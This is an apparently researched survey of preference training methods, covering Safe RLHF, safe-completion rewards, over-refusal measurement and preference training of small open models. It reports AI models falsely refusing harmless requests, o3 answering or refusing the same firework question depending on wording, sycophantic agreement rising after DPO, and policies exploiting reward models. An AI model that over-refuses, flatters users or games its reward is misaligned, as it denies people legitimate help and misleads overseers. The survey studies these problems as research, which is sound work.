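Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, sets a limit on harm and maximises helpfulness within it. A cost model $c$, trained on comparisons of harmfulness, gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into an ordinary reward, $r - \lambda c$, in which $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of harm. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the price. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, uses the rule

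$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\text{average cost} - d\big)$$

with $\alpha$ as a learning rate. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, the price rises to 1.05. Once the policy is within the limit, the price falls and helpfulness counts for more.

This largely solves the problem of comparable scales. If the cost model doubles all its scores and the limit is zero, $\lambda$ settles at half its former value and the optimal policy stays the same. But zero has to mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers, and the Bradley–Terry loss alone leaves the zero point arbitrary. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers also label each answer as safe or harmful, and added a loss term that pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

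Safe RLHF applied three rounds of training with a limit on harm to Alpaca-7B. On the paper's test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains can't be attributed to the limit on harm alone, because each round also added new comparisons and the later rounds added prompts from red-teaming.

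To test this more directly, they trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still preferred the policy trained with a changing $\lambda$. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same optimal policy, so the constraint only selects a point on the trade-off curve. The advantage must then come from how $\lambda$ changed during training, or from the wide gaps between the fixed weights.

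Safe RLHF limits the average cost of answers, so safe answers can offset a dangerous one. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −2 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero. An overconfident cost model makes this worse if it gives plainly safe answers very low costs, because those answers then offset more harm. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer but found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained policy is to meet even the average limit.

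### Setting the price without training a policy

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the same Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, in best-of-n sampling. They draw several answers to each of a small set of prompts from the reference model and score them for reward and cost. The optimal policy for a given $\lambda$ reweights these answers by $e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$, so its average cost can be estimated without training the policy. That cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the value at which it meets the limit. They call this step of fitting $\lambda$ to the limit "calibration". Best-of-n sampling then picks the answer with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

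For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a $\lambda$ of 0.6. Lower values broke the limit on new prompts, and higher values reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. With this value, best-of-n sampling had the best balance among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better.

These results depended heavily on the choice of judge. Changing $\lambda$ clearly affected the scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, but it made almost no difference when GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10. Across all the methods, GPT's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues infer that GPT merges the two qualities into a general impression, and they recommend the reward and cost models for measuring the trade-off. But the reward and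 cost models were trained on data labelled in much the same way as the training data for the models that picked the answers, so they may share those models' errors. Separate human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness would help to settle which judge is right.

### Training for a later choice

If a reward model will choose among several answers, the policy doesn't have to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in each one. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to produce a useful range of answers. *InfAlign* also trains a policy for later selection, but with one reward and one selection rule.

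They illustrate the idea with an example in which each answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One goal has the reward $1 - y^2$, which is highest at 0, and the other has $1 - (1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. A policy trained on the average of the two always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 on each, however many answers it gives. If the policy gives two answers and the user gets whichever is better for the goal that applies, the best policy spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1, and the chosen answer earns 0.83 on average. With more answers to choose from, the best policy gives answers near 0 and 1 more often.

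Inference-aware meta-alignment (IAMA) changes the reward in GRPO. For each goal, it rewards an answer by how much making that answer slightly more likely would change the expected score of the best of $n$ answers. It estimates this change from the scores of the other answers in the group, usually eight, and then combines the rewards for the different goals using fixed weights.

Takakura and colleagues used Anthropic's data to train Alpaca 7B for best-of-4 sampling. The IAMA policies achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than ordinary policies when this sampling was used but, as expected, were no better without it. The evaluation used 32-billion-parameter reward models, larger than the 4-billion-parameter ones used in training.

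The shift has a narrower meaning than usual because the training objective measures helpfulness on the answer chosen for helpfulness and harmlessness on the answer chosen for harmlessness, and these can be different answers to the same prompt. This suits a service when the goal that matters is known for each request. A chatbot that has to satisfy both goals with one answer still needs a way to combine the scores.

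### From refusing to answering safely

OpenAI changed what counts as a good response to a risky request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that training a model to either comply or refuse makes its response depend too much on how a request is worded. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, the same technical question about igniting a firework material in different wordings. It gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was more suspicious.

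Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. One model scores its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. If instructions for breaking into a car score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, their reward is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A fully safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, and an equally safe bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 gets 0.1.

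Multiplying the two scores, like summing their log-sigmoids, gives a high reward only to answers that are both helpful and harmless. It also removes the simplest problem of scale, because doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. One weakness is that a bare refusal earns hardly more than dangerous instructions. Training therefore strongly favors a helpful, safe answer over both, but if the policy can produce only those two, training favors the refusal only slightly.

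Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that also differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training / safe completions, controlled | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
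| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

The controlled result is good evidence that the trade-off curve shifted, because human judges found that helpfulness rose without a loss of safety. It doesn't isolate the effect of the product formula, because the new training also changed the example answers used in fine-tuning to include partial answers and refusals that offer alternatives.

Automatic grading of responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and kept it about the same on other requests. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that gain may come from wording, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores 2.

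The remaining failures also became less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's. The controlled comparison showed a similar shift.

These replies resemble the "hostage negotiation" that Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work with the same aim. Its own method keeps the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and includes explanations and constructive alternatives in the refusals.

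### Measuring over-refusal

A model can easily achieve a low rate of harmful answers by refusing too much, so developers also need to count its refusals of harmless requests. *Llama 2* defines a false refusal as declining a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. Declining a request the model can't carry out, such as joining a video call, doesn't count. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on responses to its ordinary helpfulness prompts and to 210 borderline prompts that look unsafe but aren't, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

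As Meta added safety data to training, its model falsely refused more prompts, both ordinary and borderline. With all the safety data included, it falsely refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts but a much larger share of borderline ones. The average helpfulness score didn't reflect the increase because so few ordinary prompts were affected.

A false-refusal rate therefore means little without a description of the prompts. For instance, XSTest uses safe prompts chosen to be confusing, so a policy would refuse ordinary users less often than its XSTest rate suggests. The rate also needs to be reported with the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, since a policy that answers everything has no false refusals.

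Counting refusals works less well for policies that give partial answers. A reply that withholds the requested details but offers a checklist may not be counted as a refusal, even if the request was harmless and the user needed the details. The four-point scale of Yuan and colleagues better distinguishes partial answers, which score 3, from complete ones, which score 4. In the controlled experiment, safe completions slightly raised the average score on benign prompts, with no loss of safety.

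They also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks, including benign ones that looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by about half a point and safety stayed the same. The helpfulness gain is an average over benign and risky prompts, so it could come from fuller answers to legitimate questions or from more useful refusals of dangerous ones.

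## What do small open models gain from preference training, and where do the gains stop?

A small open model has downloadable weights and at most about eight billion parameters, so a university group or a small company can train it further on its own hardware. Preference training has made models near the top of that range much better at mathematics, instruction following and open-ended chat, though it has taught them few new facts. Below one billion parameters, most measured gains are small or uncertain. But the studies of the smallest models also used far less data and computing power, so their results don't show how much size alone limits the gains.

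### Fifteen runs below half a billion parameters

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) put five models through supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO. The models were three sizes of Pythia and two of SmolLM2, from 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained each model separately on children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103), for a total of fifteen runs.

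The preference pairs were made without people comparing answers. In each pair, the preferred answer was the real continuation of a text, and the rejected answer was either a damaged version, with a sentence cut off halfway or the sentences shuffled, or the continuation of a different text. A reward model can learn from such pairs to recognise complete, orderly and relevant writing, but not to judge whether an answer is helpful, true or harmless.

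The table gives each model's perplexity after supervised fine-tuning, followed by the change in its average reward after PPO. A dagger marks statistically significant changes.

| Model | Stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4 / −0.08 | 70.3 / −0.19 | 115.1 / −0.06 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0 / +0.23 | 18.8 / −0.19 | 24.4 / +0.02 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5 / +0.24 | 29.4 / −0.20 | 53.5 / +0.04 |
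| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3 / +0.72† | 12.7 / 0.00 | 16.7 / +0.27† |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5 / +1.36† | 16.2 / −0.26 | 25.4 / −1.04† |

Three runs improved significantly, one got significantly worse, and eleven showed no clear change. Even if PPO had no effect, fifteen tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about half the time. The gain for SmolLM2-360M on Wikipedia (p of about 0.02) could be such a false positive. The evidence for the other two gains and the loss is much stronger, with p below 0.001.

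On stories, the two larger models' answers after PPO beat their answers from before it about 60% of the time. However, Haque and colleagues calculated these win rates using scores from the reward model used in training, so a policy that had learned to exploit that reward model would also appear to win. Severe exploitation is unlikely because the policies' perplexity stayed within 15% of its starting value, but nobody checked whether people prefer the new answers.

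The same reward models scored SmolLM2-360M after PPO higher than the official instruction-tuned version on stories and Wikipedia, but lower on news. The model was already ahead on stories and Wikipedia after supervised fine-tuning, and the reward models were trained on those same two kinds of text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about general quality.

### Does a fluent starting model guarantee a gain?

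Haque and colleagues argue that PPO works at any model size if the starting model is fluent and the reward model can distinguish good text from bad. A fluent model writes text similar to the reward model's training data, where the scores are more reliable. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a starting perplexity below 20, which means the model is, on average, less uncertain about the next token than if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

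Their own runs show that a starting perplexity below 20 does not guarantee a significant gain. Eight of the fifteen runs started below 20, but only three of those gained significantly. Two more had small positive changes that could be noise, and the other three stayed level or got slightly worse. None of the seven runs that started above 20 gained significantly, so starting below 20 may be necessary. This is tentative because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing these results. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which Pythia and SmolLM2 do differently.

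The kind of text seems to matter too. PPO did not raise the reward in any of the five news runs, although three of them started below 20. The reward models for news may have given too little useful signal, which would fit the second condition in the hypothesis. But the paper doesn't report the reward models' accuracy, so that condition can't be checked independently.

The results don't rule out model size as an explanation either. SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-410M were about equally fluent on stories, with perplexities of 7.0 and 6.5, but only Pythia-410M clearly improved. All three significant gains came from the two largest models. Haque and colleagues also built each reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, so the smallest policies had the smallest reward models, and a failed run could be due to the size of either one.

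### Software failures that look like limits of size

Some apparent limits of small models turned out to be faults in the training software. Haque and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones called an adapter. They found three ways PPO could fail.

| What happened | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The policy never changed | The software froze the adapter as well | Merge the fine-tuned adapter into the model, then attach a new one that can learn |
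| Probability ratios exceeded one million | A 16-bit number format lost the small difference between two log-probabilities | Use 32-bit numbers throughout PPO |
| The policy wrote incoherent text | Extreme rewards pushed it towards text that the reference model considered very unlikely | Limit the rewards, skip unstable updates and restore the last good weights after a numerical error |

The ratios in the second row compare a token's probabilities before and after an update, and PPO uses them to limit how far the policy moves. The overflow affected models with fewer than 200 million parameters. The researchers whitened the rewards, clipped them at three standard deviations, and skipped any minibatch whose average ratio exceeded 5.

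The frozen adapter is the easiest fault to misdiagnose. The policy still generates answers, the reward model scores them and the software calculates a loss, so a researcher could conclude that the model is too small to learn when its weights were never updated.

Haque and colleagues tested the fixes on Pythia-70M using stories. Without the fixes, the reward did not change. When the researchers only unfroze the adapter, training crashed in the first mini-batch. With all the fixes, training completed its 250 steps, but the reward still didn't improve.

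The training was also short. At 32 answers per step, each policy learned from only about 8,000 answers, and all the experiments together took about 16 GPU-hours. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that longer training, or comparisons made by people, might give better results.

### Imitation, comparisons or both?

DPO avoids some of these problems because it needs no separate reward model. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on OPT-350M, an open model from Meta. Both methods used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, while DPO trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The comparison also included the original model and a version trained with both methods, one after the other.

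| Version | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

The large rise in helpfulness after supervised fine-tuning is the clearest result. The smaller differences are much less certain, because each percentage comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven points. Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning produced five more helpful answers and two fewer harmless ones. According to the paper's abstract, the combination was best on every measure, but in the table supervised fine-tuning alone did better on harmlessness.

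The scoring adds further doubt. One OpenAssistant reward model judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, and its training data had included Anthropic's comparisons. Pant inspected examples to set the thresholds, counting an answer as harmless if it scored at least −3 and as helpful if it scored above −2. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero across prompts, so the same threshold can be stricter on some prompts than on others. On the harmlessness prompts, all four versions averaged between −3.52 and −3.68, and the combined version scored lowest. The original model also gave some empty or irrelevant replies, which Pant suspects made it look less harmful than it was.

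DPO also had a smaller training budget than supervised fine-tuning. It made one pass through the data instead of two and updated only a LoRA adapter. So the experiment can't show whether supervised fine-tuning is the better method for a model of this size. Chehbouni and colleagues had already shown with GPT-2 large that DPO on the same dataset can greatly change the safety behaviour of a model with fewer than one billion parameters. The weak harmlessness results for OPT-350M are therefore more likely to come from the training budget, the data or the scoring than from a fixed limit set by the model's size.

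*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In its tests on small models with modest amounts of data, DPO added only marginal gains to strong supervised fine-tuning. Whether training updated all the weights or only an adapter mattered more than whether it included a preference stage.

DPO can also make a small model more confident in its preferences without making it more accurate. *MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a medical question-answering model with about 100 million parameters. Training sharply widened the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy barely changed. The paper concludes that DPO refined distinctions the model could already make and did not add knowledge. The gaps in DPO's implicit reward grew while the ranking of answers stayed almost the same, which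 is how a reward model becomes overconfident.

Poor settings may explain other weak results. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested several preference methods on SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It retuned every method because the best settings could differ greatly from those for models with seven or eight billion parameters. The small models could then reach higher win rates than the larger ones, so researchers who copy settings from a larger model may underestimate what a small one can learn. Methods that used ratings of each answer's quality, as well as which answer was better, also had a larger advantage on the small models.

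### What the preference stage adds at seven and eight billion parameters

Two open projects from the Allen Institute for AI published scores for their models after each training stage, so readers can isolate the effect of the preference stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama 3.1, while *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) trained its own models from scratch. Both used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Tülu's last stage rewarded only answers that a program could check, while Olmo's also used a language model to judge general chat.

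These projects used far more data and compute than the studies of models below one billion parameters. Tülu 3 used about 940,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 354,000 preference pairs. DPO for the eight-billion-parameter version took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs. That is five times as many GPU-hours as Haque and colleagues used for all their experiments, and the H100s are faster than their hardware.

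The table gives each model's scores after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training. The projects ran some of the tests differently, so scores are comparable across the stages of one model but not between models.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 |
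| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 81.4 / 78.6 / 79.2 | 69.8 / 72.9 / 77.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 16.5 / 20.7 / 14.1 |
| Safety | 93.1 / 87.2 / 85.5 | 89.5 / 89.9 / 87.6 |

DPO had its largest effect on chat, where a language model compares whole answers and style counts. Mathematics scores also rose substantially, by 10.5 points for Tülu and 14.5 for Olmo. General knowledge scores rose by only two or three points. Tülu's recall of facts did not improve, while Olmo's rose by four points with DPO and then fell below its starting level. A model is unlikely to learn facts in one stage and lose them in the next, so these changes may have more to do with how Olmo phrases its answers or how often it tries to answer.

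The gain in instruction following depended on how much the model had already learned. Tülu's score rose by more than eight points, but Olmo had already reached Tülu's final level through supervised fine-tuning and gained almost nothing from DPO. Some of Tülu's improvement came from preference pairs made specially for this skill. The researchers removed or relaxed one requirement in an instruction, such as the number of paragraphs, and used the answer to that easier version as the rejected answer. Pairs made specially for mathematics and programming didn't improve Tülu's scores in those subjects.

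The preference stage of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, appears to have improved instruction-following even more. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced the model, which learned from preference pairs with a variant of DPO called anchored preference optimisation. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's account of the training, this stage added 15 to 20 points on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The stage also had a drawback for long texts. Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, reports that Hugging Face merged the resulting weights with an earlier version to keep the model's performance on them.

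The same general recipe can work for smaller models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Olmo 3, found that the Tülu 3 stages transferred easily to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models with 1 and 32 billion parameters used very similar recipes.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

Many of the pairs in these recipes contain no human judgement, so calling them "preference" pairs can be misleading. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one write the rejected answer. They call this delta learning because the policy learns from the difference in quality between the two answers. No one checked which answer people would choose, so these pairs provide no data on how often people prefer each answer, which would be needed to calibrate the policy's implicit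 reward.

The contrast between preferred and rejected answers is useful even when the preferred answers alone are not. Ettinger and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and compared imitating the larger model's answers with running DPO on the preference pairs.

| Training | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.3 |
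| More supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on preferred and rejected answers | 72.9 |

Imitation lowered every score, and the researchers suspect this is because the preferred answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. DPO doesn't require the preferred answer to be better than what the model can write, only better than the rejected one in some useful way. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, show a similar contrast on school mathematics. Training on weak data took a model from 76.0% to either 46.4%, apparently through imitation, or 81.5%, apparently through DPO.

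DPO also seems to have extended what the Olmo reasoning model could do. After DPO, the model solved a larger share of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, so it gained more than consistency on problems it could already solve. This goes further than the *MedLLM* result, but the Olmo model was about 70 times larger and had already trained on more than two million examples.

Stronger answers do not automatically make better preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues updated their older method, in which a GPT model judges answers from several models, by using a newer judge and stronger models to write the answers, but saw no overall improvement. Most of the answers were good, so the preferred and rejected ones differed too little. They then included some answers from weak models for every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. The average score rose from 55.4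 to 57.4. Pairs from delta learning gave 57.6, and a combination of both kinds gave 60.4, compared with 51.9 before DPO.

More preference pairs do not always help. Olmo's scores on chat and logic puzzles rose until it had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Its score on competition mathematics was still rising at that point. The best amount of preference data therefore depends on the skill, and Ettinger and colleagues chose both that amount and the learning rate by trial.

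A policy can also pick up the larger model's habits. In a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so DPO would have taught the policy to write long answers. Ettinger and colleagues removed chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model did worse on mathematics, where longer working helps, immediately after DPO, but better after reinforcement learning. They think a concise model makes better use of the limited space for each answer.

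Sycophancy is harder to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT. As the title indicates, the pairs don't have to be about agreeing with users to have this effect. The same contrast that improves a small model's mathematics can therefore also cause unwanted behaviour, which benchmarks of ability won't detect.

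### Is a separate reward model worth the cost?

Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on an early version of Tülu 3, using UltraFeedback for both.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.7 |
| PPO with a reward model, two settings | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Standard DPO | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO, six settings | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO, which divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, was the only method that improved on the starting model, and only with some settings. Its best and worst settings differed by 10.5 points, far more than the difference between PPO and standard DPO. Comparing methods using one setting for each is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

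In a later test on a better data mix, PPO's average was close to DPO's but still slightly lower. PPO took 28 hours on two machines and DPO took four hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model only once, without trying to improve it, and they say more tuning might have raised PPO's score. In later tests by Malik and colleagues, PPO matched DPO. DPO is the more practical choice for a group with a small budget, but these results don't show that its best achievable performance is higher than PPO's.

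Results for smaller models are mixed as well. *D2PO* (2024) compared PPO with standard DPO on four tasks where an exact reward was available, three with OPT-125M and one with OPT-1.3B. PPO did better on two tasks and standard DPO on the other two. A variant that kept the DPO loss but used a fixed reward model to rank answers during training beat standard DPO on all four. This suggests that a small policy can benefit from a reward model even if PPO is not the best way to use it.

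### Does preference training still cost small models other abilities?

An alignment tax is a loss of general ability caused by training on human preferences. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their smaller models did worse on many standard benchmarks after RLHF, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well or better. Size was not the only factor, since Ouyang and colleagues saw losses on some benchmarks at 175 billion parameters that same year. They reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text into PPO training.

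Newer models of seven or eight billion parameters don't show a general loss of ability. Tülu 3 8B's average over all tests rose from 60.6 to 64.7 with DPO, although its programming and safety scores fell. But these comparisons start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so they leave out any ability lost at that stage.

Preference training can raise or lower mathematics scores, even among models of about the same size. In Xiao, Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered Zephyr-7B's score on school mathematics. Tülu 3 8B's score on the same benchmark rose from 76.2 to 84.3 with length-normalised DPO and a broader set of pairs. The two models also had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that a model of this size need not lose mathematical ability in preference training.

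The larger Tülu and Olmo models provide a better test of how model size affects the gains, because each family used nearly the same recipe at every size. The table gives the change in score from DPO alone.

| Test | Tülu 8B | Tülu 70B | Tülu 405B | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +8.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Chat | +21.1 | +23.3 | +19.4 | +21.5 | +27.5 |
| Mathematics | +10.5 | +8.6 | −3.5 | +14.5 | +12.2 |
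| General knowledge | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Recall of facts | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| Safety | −5.9 | −5.4 | −2.2 | +0.4 | −3.2 |

In each family, the smallest model gained at least as much in mathematics as the larger ones, and about as much in general knowledge. Its losses were not consistently larger. Tülu lost nearly as much safety at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion, and only the larger Olmo model lost any. Above seven billion parameters, the training recipe and the starting scores seem to matter more than size.

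No comparable series exists below one billion parameters. Haque and colleagues measured the text's fluency and variety but not general abilities, and the *MedLLM* result concerns only medical questions. The losses Bai and colleagues found in very small models may therefore still occur, and it is unclear whether better data and settings would remove them.

### Small policies do not need small reward models

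Bai and colleagues found that small reward models are easier to exploit, and Zeng and colleagues' Pythia reward models were less accurate than their larger LLaMA2 one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that larger ones allowed more real improvement before over-optimisation set in. Small reward models are also more sensitive to the weights given to helpfulness and harmlessness in the loss.

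This limit applies only to the reward model. The reward model is needed only during training, so a developer can use a large one to train a policy small enough for a phone. Training then takes more memory and computing time. Malik and colleagues found that the larger reward model also has to suit the policy.

The experiments below half a billion parameters did not separate these effects, because each policy learned from a reward model of its own size. Pythia-70M might have improved with a better reward model, or it might have been unable to learn from any. More data can also improve a small reward model, especially when the pairs come from the policy it will score. Haque and colleagues used synthetic pairs containing cut-off and shuffled sentences, which are easy to recognise and may be quite unlike a fluent policy's mistakes.

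### Safety behaviour can fade in later training

Tülu 3 learned most of its safety behaviour during supervised fine-tuning and lost some of it afterwards. The eight-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 with DPO, then to 85.5 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instructions. Safety fell during DPO even though the data included prompts about safety. Later training does not have to reduce safety, since Olmo's reasoning model improved at both stages, from 65.8 to 67.7 and then to 70.7.

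The risk continues after release, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Adapting it to a new task may unintentionally weaken its safety behaviour, and a single average score won't show which protections have changed. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) warn in *Addition by Subtraction* that safety training in language models can be fragile, and consider this a particular concern when the weights are public. Larger models have the same problem, but small ones take the least compute to adapt. Published safety scores apply only to the weights the developer tested, so anyone who fine-tunes a model needs to repeat the tests for both harmful answers and over-refusal.
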